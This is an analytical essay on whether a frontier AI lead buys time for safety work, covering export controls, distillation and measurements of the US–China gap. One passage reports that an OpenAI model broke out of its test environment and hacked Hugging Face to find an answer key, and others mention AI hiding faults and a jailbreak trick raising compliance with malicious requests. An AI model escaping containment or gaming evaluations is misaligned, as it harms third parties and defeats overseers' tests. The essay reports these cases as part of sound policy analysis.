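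Another commenter pointed out that a company can also sell what its technology does without revealing how it works. Google has sold advertising alongside its search results for decades without publishing its ranking methods. AI companies do something similar when they charge for access to a model but keep its weights secret. This weakens Christiano's objection considerably, although customers can still use the model's answers for distillation.

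### Compute, revenue and unreleased models

People who expect today's leaders to stay ahead often point to compute, because the top American companies have considerably more of it than their Chinese rivals. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom argues that if everyone had the same algorithms, differences in performance would come mainly from compute and data. He also thinks a single company is less likely to control most of the world's compute than to make a critical breakthrough in algorithms, because compute is fairly widely distributed and anyone with enough money can buy it.

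A leader with more compute can keep its lead without extending it. Suppose capability depended only on compute, the leader had three times as much as the follower, and both tripled their supply every year. The follower would have today what the leader had a year ago, so it would stay 12 months behind. To extend the lead to two years, the leader would need nine times as much compute as the follower.

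A company with the best model could use its revenue to keep its lead, since it can charge more for the model and buy more chips. According to Kokotajlo's review, a known leader also finds it easier to attract investors and talented staff. The leader may also learn from its users' data, or lobby for regulations that make it harder for new competitors to enter. But these advantages have to bring in money faster than followers can raise it, and a follower backed by a rich parent company or government may not need customers.

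The leader can also keep its best model for internal use, as the companies do in Kokotajlo's scenario. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot access. Public comparisons will not include it either, so the leader may be further ahead than it appears. How much this extends the lead depends largely on how much the model speeds up the company's own research.

Secrecy also has a commercial cost. Suppose a company sells a model that is six months behind its best one. A rival that copied it perfectly would still be behind by six months plus the time the copying took. But the company would be competing for customers with an older model than it could have sold them.

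## The case that a short lead is still worth protecting

A lead can be useful even if it is temporary and doesn't let anyone dominate the world. A developer that is a few months ahead when its systems first become dangerous can use those months to test them, improve their safeguards and help others prepare. Governments may be able to lengthen the lead by making it harder for rivals to copy models and buy chips. Anthropic and Dario Amodei have made similar arguments in several essays, mostly about the United States and China.

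Dario Amodei defended chip export controls in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching American models at lower cost. In passages reproduced in the forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that a lead over authoritarian rivals would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully. According to Quartz, he opposes any chip sales to the Chinese Communist Party in that essay and favours regulation that gains time without halting progress.

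### Protecting the lead

In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months. He said it could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On those figures, distillation has cut the lead by about half.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) suggests that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted on both chips and distillation. It recommends that governments stop chip smuggling, close the loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and punish companies that use fake accounts to distil models.

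All this assumes that Chinese companies owe much of their speed to American chips and models, and that governments can cut off the supply. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that these companies also do serious research of their own, so ending distillation attacks would slow their progress but not stop it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. According to the forum post on Amodei's 2025 essay, China could steal the first very capable models almost immediately, though it would probably lack the chips to run enough copies to compete.

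Anthropic sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so it would benefit from these policies even if nobody used the lead for safety.

### Holding it until the systems are dangerous

A leader that slows down too early uses up its lead on systems that can't do much harm. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* adds that slowing down later lets more capable AI do more of the safety work and lets researchers study systems closer to the ones they are worried about.

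If the lead is steady, nothing is lost by waiting to use it for safety work. But suppose a six-month lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month. After a year, only 3.6 months remain, so waiting is worthwhile only if a month of safety work is by then at least 6 / 3.6, or about 1.7, times as valuable as it is now.

The leader also has to recognise the right moment, which is harder if an AI hides its faults, as Kokotajlo warns in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even the leading companies struggle to contain the systems they are testing. Shortly before the interview, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key.

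A developer with a lead may also not want to use it to slow down. It has to move fast to keep the lead until the time comes to slow down, and by then its investors, staff and government may have spent years trying to stay ahead. In the more hopeful of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. The companies continue to release much more capable models, while democracies get "breathing room" to set rules and norms. But if the lead is still growing, the companies have probably not used much of it to slow down.

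### Spending it

The best example so far of a useful short lead comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

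Here a few months were clearly worth having, because defenders could fix bugs before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic could provide this benefit by limiting who used the model, without stopping its research. But much of the world's software lacks a team like Firefox's that can act quickly on a bug report, so its users would need a longer head start.

Testing and safeguards require restraint. Anthropic argues that when rivals are level or close behind, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments become reluctant to regulate. A longer lead would relieve that pressure, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone used the extra time well.

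The argument also depends on the followers being less careful than the leader. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about protection against misuse, but weaker evidence about which companies would stop training a model that seemed to be deceiving them. The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to assume that American companies would.

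Kokotajlo doubts that even a careful leader could make very capable AI safe in a few months. He expects that developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes repeat a training run with a different design. The *ai2040* roadmap concedes that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan.

### A country's lead and a company's lead

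Chhabra's figure of six to nine months is the gap between American and Chinese models. A single American company may have a far shorter lead, because its closest rival is often another American company. The competitor that overtakes the leader in the *ai2040* roadmap could be American or foreign.

For a company that stops alone,

safety time = the smaller of its gap to the nearest less careful domestic rival and its gap to the nearest less careful foreign rival

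Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of a less careful American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese company.

| | Chinese gap of 6 months | Chinese gap of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| The leader slows down alone | 1 month | 1 month |
| All American companies slow down together | 6 months | 18 months |

Export controls could triple the US lead over China without giving the leading company any extra time. A large lead over China would also not trigger Anthropic's promise to delay development if an American rival were only weeks behind.

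Competition between American companies may lengthen the national lead, because each pushes the frontier forward, but it also makes slowing down for safety harder for any one of them. The government would have to make them all slow down together to turn that lead into time for safety work. Amodei supports domestic regulation, and Quartz reports that he cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early models. But those are mainly transparency laws, which don't hold every company to the same pace. Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview includes a stronger proposal to limit research to perhaps 20% of companies' compute and reserve the rest for customers.

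Such rules may be more feasible than they sound. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition to give the government the power to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

### Whether protection provokes rivals

A country that tries to slow its rival may instead prompt it to speed up. China has objected to American restrictions for years. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and turning trade and technology into weapons.

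The leader's intentions can look very different from abroad. Anthropic writes that an "overwhelming AI advantage" would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing, which is unlikely to reassure anyone there. After the release of Mythos Preview, one Chinese security analyst compared China to a side still sharpening its swords while its opponent had acquired an automatic Gatling gun. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on one of Amodei's later policy essays argues that there is a gap between technology companies' safety claims and their concrete interests.

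There is less evidence that restrictions make China develop AI faster. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests they might, because Chinese engineers have learned to use scarce chips more efficiently. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls. That suggests China would have competed hard anyway, but the controls could still have made it try harder.

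People can also support the restrictions without the hostile language. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar criticism of people who want to slow AI down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo thinks talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful story, because whoever "wins" would lose control of the AI.

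### Trading the lead for an agreement

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States could gain much more time by giving up its lead than by using it to slow down. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, he and his colleagues describe an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo calls the alternative, slowing down a little while staying ahead of China, "Plan C" or "burn the lead". He estimates the American lead at about six months, so Plan C can gain only a few months.

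The agreement, called Plan A, depends on each country being able to check what the other is doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the main steps:

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which come from only a few factories.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and the huge amounts of power that data centres use. The scenario's authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
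- They move the chips to data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor.
- They set a limit on AI capability and raise it together.

The same authors estimate that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Outside researchers could then look for dangerous methods without relying on the companies or a single regulator. Other developers would catch up, which Kokotajlo considers an advantage because he fears one company or country could gain too much power. Anthropic takes almost the opposite view in its policy paper, arguing that democracies should stay well ahead so that they can set the rules.

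Plan A has a serious weakness if the agreement collapses. The world would by then have many more chips, and a new race could be much faster than the one the agreement had stopped. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. That is roughly a square-root rule:

research speed ∝ √compute

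With a hundred times as much compute, a year's progress would take about five weeks. The plan therefore calls for kill switches that let either country destroy the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

Agreements between rivals often don't last ten years. Astral Codex Ten itself notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that Russia's war in Ukraine helped end the last major nuclear treaty between Russia and the United States. The monitoring technology also needs another year or two of development. The scenario puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%.

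Even so, a 5% chance of a ten-year delay gives an expected delay of six months, about as long as the American lead by Kokotajlo's estimate. The comparison is crude because a small chance of ten years differs from a reliable six months, but a lead doesn't reliably provide time for safety work either.

Governments may be able to protect a lead and pursue an agreement at first. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept Plan A partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Anthropic likewise thinks that talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. An American lead could help bring about an agreement if the United States were willing to give up that lead in return. In the scenario's shorter stories about what happens without a deal, negotiations fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance.

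Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about where to begin. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Because much of China's progress builds on American work, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

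## How far behind the followers are

Chhabra and Kokotajlo estimate the American lead over China at about six to nine months. Measurements published in 2026 range from six weeks to more than eight months. Some of the widest disagreements are about a single model, because evaluators use different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

### From test scores to months

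To measure the gap in months, an evaluator has to combine a follower's model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into one measure of ability, then find out when the leader's models first reached that level.

For the first step, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from exam marking. Item response theory starts with a table of which students answered which questions correctly, and estimates from it how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026) treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is a logistic function of the difference:

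p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), simplify to e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

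In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times (10^1.15) those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

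V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so V4 Pro's backward-looking gap was about eight months. GPT-5.5's fourteenfold advantage is roughly what OpenAI gained in that time.

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, also uses item response theory, but for each benchmark it adds a second number that measures how steeply scores rise with ability. To measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI takes the best open model available on each day, finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and averages the delays.

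The size of the gap depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of them. By that rule, the average gap from January to May 2026 was four months. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would be six months.

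### The measurements

Epoch AI, which has the longest series, found in October 2025 that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of about 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The four-month figure for early 2026 is well within that interval. The gap closed for a while in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

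Chinese models have been further behind. Epoch AI found that, among models released up to December 2025, Chinese ones had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

Open models lagged by only half as much as Chinese models over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that some of the best early open models, such as Llama, were not Chinese. Epoch also used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, which required a follower to come within one ECI point of the older model.

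CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind, a much larger gap than DeepSeek's own results implied. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2 was level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking skills matched those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

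The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap for hacking skills alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026. It used two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. In the second, models tried to break into a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

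AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or long-range planning.

Two other groups got similar results for hacking. Lyptus Research measured the length of tasks models can complete, in hours of human work, and found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The most recent estimate, from 16 October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies. It puts GLM-5.3, then the best open model at hacking, six to seven months behind.

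The same list includes a very different test from September, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind on that too.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, seemed at first to have almost closed the gap. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of those models was more than 49 days older than K3.

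The testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into a score from 0 to 100, ranked K3 third in the world. K3 lagged American models by about 1.5 months, according to scaling01's calculation from the dates when those models had reached similar scores.

On the ECI, the lag was three times as long. K3's preliminary score of 155.5 matched the best American models of early February, a little over five months earlier. The 90% interval is 153.9 to 158.2. On the scores Epoch published in May, the American frontier crossed that range between December 2025 and late April 2026, so K3's lag on the ECI could be anywhere from three to seven months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

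K3 did much worse at building working attacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code, while the most capable American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

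The testers did not convert these results into months, and their overall hacking score for K3 depends entirely on the Chrome benchmark. K3 did better than the averages suggest in one respect, because it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed it before, and the best of those succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

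Other models have also had results as different as K3's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores to date earlier open models in the same way. AISI and CAISI also tested two of those models.

| Lag in months | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| ECI (scaling01's estimate) | – | – | 4.4 to 5.3 |
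| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 | – |
| CAISI, overall | 8 | 6 | – |
| AISI, simulated network | More than 7 | Just under 7 | – |

### Why the answers differ

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known public benchmark, which raises its score more than it improves its general ability. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks such training is a plausible reason. Jack Clark suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned K3 in this way, though he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

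CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit this explanation. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on a public science benchmark (74% to 72%) and on all three mathematics benchmarks. It scored lower on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language (44% to 60%), and on ARC-AGI-2, a largely private set of abstract puzzles (46% to 63%).

But secrecy may be only part of the reason, because difficult tests seem to reveal larger gaps whether or not developers have seen them. On the mathematics benchmarks, every model scored at least 90%, which left little room for a better model to score higher. V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking challenges, which are public but much harder.

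The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Twenty-four of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. None tested hacking, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. Agentic and short coding tasks also make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so the index is better evidence of a model's usefulness for everyday office work than of its general ability.

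Even evaluators who don't sell models can choose benchmarks that make the followers look better than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) picked four recent agentic benchmarks, and K3 may have a higher combined score than Fable 5. They still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

Hosting affects open models' scores in particular, because whoever runs the model chooses the hardware, software and settings. A small mistake can lower the scores without anyone noticing, which makes the gap look larger than it is. To avoid this, CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, because without it the scores were 5% to 10% lower. AISI did no special tuning and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models.

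Unreleased models make it look smaller. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June. A comparison of release dates misses those months. Followers may hold models back as well, so the correction is:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days, or nearly four months, between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. If a follower releases a model one month after finishing it, and five months after Anthropic releases a comparable one, then it finished the model nearly eight months after Anthropic did.

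This correction does not necessarily mean the gap is growing. OpenAI waited 218 days before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, so delays that long are not new. If the leader's delay has shortened since then, older public estimates of the lag understate it by more than recent ones do.

### Objections to CAISI's method

Governments are likely to rely on CAISI's figures, which tend to show the largest gaps. Its eight-month figure for V4 Pro depends heavily on a few tests. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test, so one set of puzzles had a large effect on the total. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the rest of that score.

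The assessment of GLM-5.2 two months later had no abstract-reasoning test. Some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six may therefore come from leaving out a subject in which Chinese models are weak.

The statistical model also assumes that every task is equally good at telling strong models from weak ones, whereas the ECI lets that vary between benchmarks. CAISI says it chose this simpler model partly because it predicts results well. But the fourteenfold advantage is an estimate from the fitted model, and the raw scores show a smaller gap. On the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times as high. Averaging across a benchmark shrinks the difference because it includes tasks that both models find easy and tasks that neither can do.

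Another objection concerns the limit on how many tokens, or short pieces of words, a model may read and write during a task. CAISI set a limit of one million weighted tokens for its hacking challenges and for PortBench. Such limits can greatly affect results. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of hacking task that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That length has recently been doubling every 5.7 months, so raising the limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress.

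Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out price. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could give V4 Pro many more attempts, which would narrow the gap in practice, at least on tasks where success is easy to check.

Outsiders can't check results on PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks private. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. AISI used different tasks and reached the same four-month figure for GLM-5.2's hacking skills, which is good evidence that CAISI is not simply exaggerating.

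### Gaps between American developers

The leading American companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. These are Epoch's scores for the best models that each released between February and May 2026, with Moonshot's for comparison:

| Released in 2026 | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 |
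| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

Google took the public lead from OpenAI on 19 February and lost it two weeks later. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released in April, reached a level that Google had passed eight weeks before. Meta's Muse Spark was about nine weeks behind, and Kimi K2.6 about five months. Most of the American scores are too close for Epoch to separate with confidence, since the margins of error are several points wide.

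Counting unreleased models could easily change the order. Anthropic was two months behind on public models in April, but it probably had the best model overall. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 (range 158 to 166).

The ranking of developers also depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis scores, scaling01 found that OpenAI and Anthropic had followed almost the same path, while Google had fallen behind the Chinese developers. In the latest period Cloutier and colleagues studied, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average. At that pace, whichever company released most recently will often look like the leader.

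A recent result in mathematics suggests that the unreleased models are close too. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem is an algebraic version of P versus NP, and mathematicians had been trying to solve it since the late 1970s. Neither company was alone in claiming the result for long, although one may have had the ability earlier and hurried to publish a proof it had held for some time.

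If the leading company slowed down alone and its nearest American rival were less careful, the leader would, by these figures, have at most about two months for safety work, and perhaps only weeks.

### Narrowing, flat or widening

Different methods give very different estimates of the gap, so the best evidence of a trend comes from comparing each series with its own earlier figures. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap fell sharply. According to yaroslavvb, DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 only matched a closed model from 9.8 months earlier. By the first half of 2026 the lag was roughly two to three and a half months, and K3 then cut it to 1.5 months.

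Cloutier and colleagues also find that the gap is narrowing. They divide the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the period. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began a period in September 2024. In the current period, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2, its strongest competitor at the time. Cloutier and colleagues say the time halves with each period, which roughly fits the result for Claude Opus 4.5 but overstates the drop for GPT-5.2.

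AISI's hacking tests also showed the gap narrowing between 2025 and mid-2026. But on the ECI, the average gap between open and closed models was about the same in early 2026 as over the previous three years.

Estimates from the last three months of 2026 differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (9 October 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the performance gap had fallen to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the figures come from analysts at an American company.

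A 3% gap is hard to interpret because strong models bunch together near the top of a scale that stops at 100, so a small percentage could represent several months of work. Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's figure was presumably still far higher, so the two are clearly measuring different things. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimates the gap at two to three months.

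Epoch's result of six to seven months for hacking came a week later and does not suggest further narrowing. It is near the upper end of AISI's range from July, though the two use different tests. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on them. This warning about what may happen is weaker evidence than a measured change.

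Followers gained ground on public and agentic tests until the summer of 2026, while the gap on the broader ECI stayed roughly flat. There is not yet enough evidence that the gap has started to widen. A reasonable estimate is that the best Chinese models lag by four to eight months on broad or difficult tests, without accounting for unreleased models.

Even with a perfect measurement of the gap, a leader would not know how much time it would gain by slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that governments should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, researchers and data from what depends on the United States, for example through distillation and smuggled chips.

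Suppose a follower is 8 ECI points behind and gains 16 a year. It would reach the leader's present level in six months. If a quarter of its speed comes from American models that keep improving, and the leader's pause removes that help, the follower gains 12 points a year and needs eight months. If it can make all of its progress alone, it still needs six months.

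## Training on a rival's outputs, and the defences against it

How much a follower would slow down if the leader stopped depends largely on how much the follower gains from distillation. Three American security agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how Chinese companies develop AI, but several researchers who train models think it gives those companies only a useful start.

### From probabilities to text

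A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to reproduce all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's, training tries to minimise

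loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

where the sum covers every possible token. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose a teacher model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. A student model that sees those probabilities learns all of them from one example, while one that sees only the teacher's text gets a single word, usually "Canberra", and would need about 100 answers to learn the 90% figure to within roughly three percentage points.

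Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of its probabilities for rivals to use the original distillation method, so rivals train on its text instead. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this. The most valuable text is the reasoning the model writes before it answers, because it shows the rival's model how to reach a solution. American companies usually show customers only a summary of this reasoning.

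Developers also use a rival's model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade the student model's answers, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. This work runs on American companies' chips, which frees the follower's own chips for other uses.

### What it saves and where it stops

Distillation saves compute because the teacher's developer has already run the failed attempts. Modern models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A model that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts to produce one success to reward. If training on a stronger model's worked solutions first raises its success rate to one in 20, it needs about 20. This saving is largest at the start, since reinforcement learning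 also raises the success rate as it goes on.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation could bring a developer close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute. The evidence is patchy. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. Compared with ordinary models, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and at least a hundred times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

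The R1 students also show what a small model loses. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and its "active" parameters are the ones it uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
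| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student does well on MATH for its size, but on GPQA it keeps only about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing, which would score 25% because each question has four choices. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities.

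The leading Chinese models are large, so this limit matters less for them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion total parameters. But a follower needs a lot of compute to train a student of that size, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists compute as one of the factors that determine how capable a student becomes.

Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can achieve, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts, which a rival's text can't replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, according to Interconnects. Epoch therefore doubts that distillation can make up for the tenfold compute gap between the richest developers and many of their followers.

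A saving of several times would still be large enough to matter. Chhabra, of Anthropic, said that without distillation the American lead would be 12 to 18 months instead of six to nine. If a follower's compute triples every year, a threefold saving is worth a year of growth, and in general

months gained = 12 × log(saving) / log(3)

A follower would then have to cut the compute it needs for training by a factor of 1.7 to gain six months, or 2.3 to gain nine. Chhabra's figures are therefore possible if Epoch's guess is right. But compute is not the only thing that holds followers back, and the saving may apply to only part of their training.

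### The alleged campaigns

After R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

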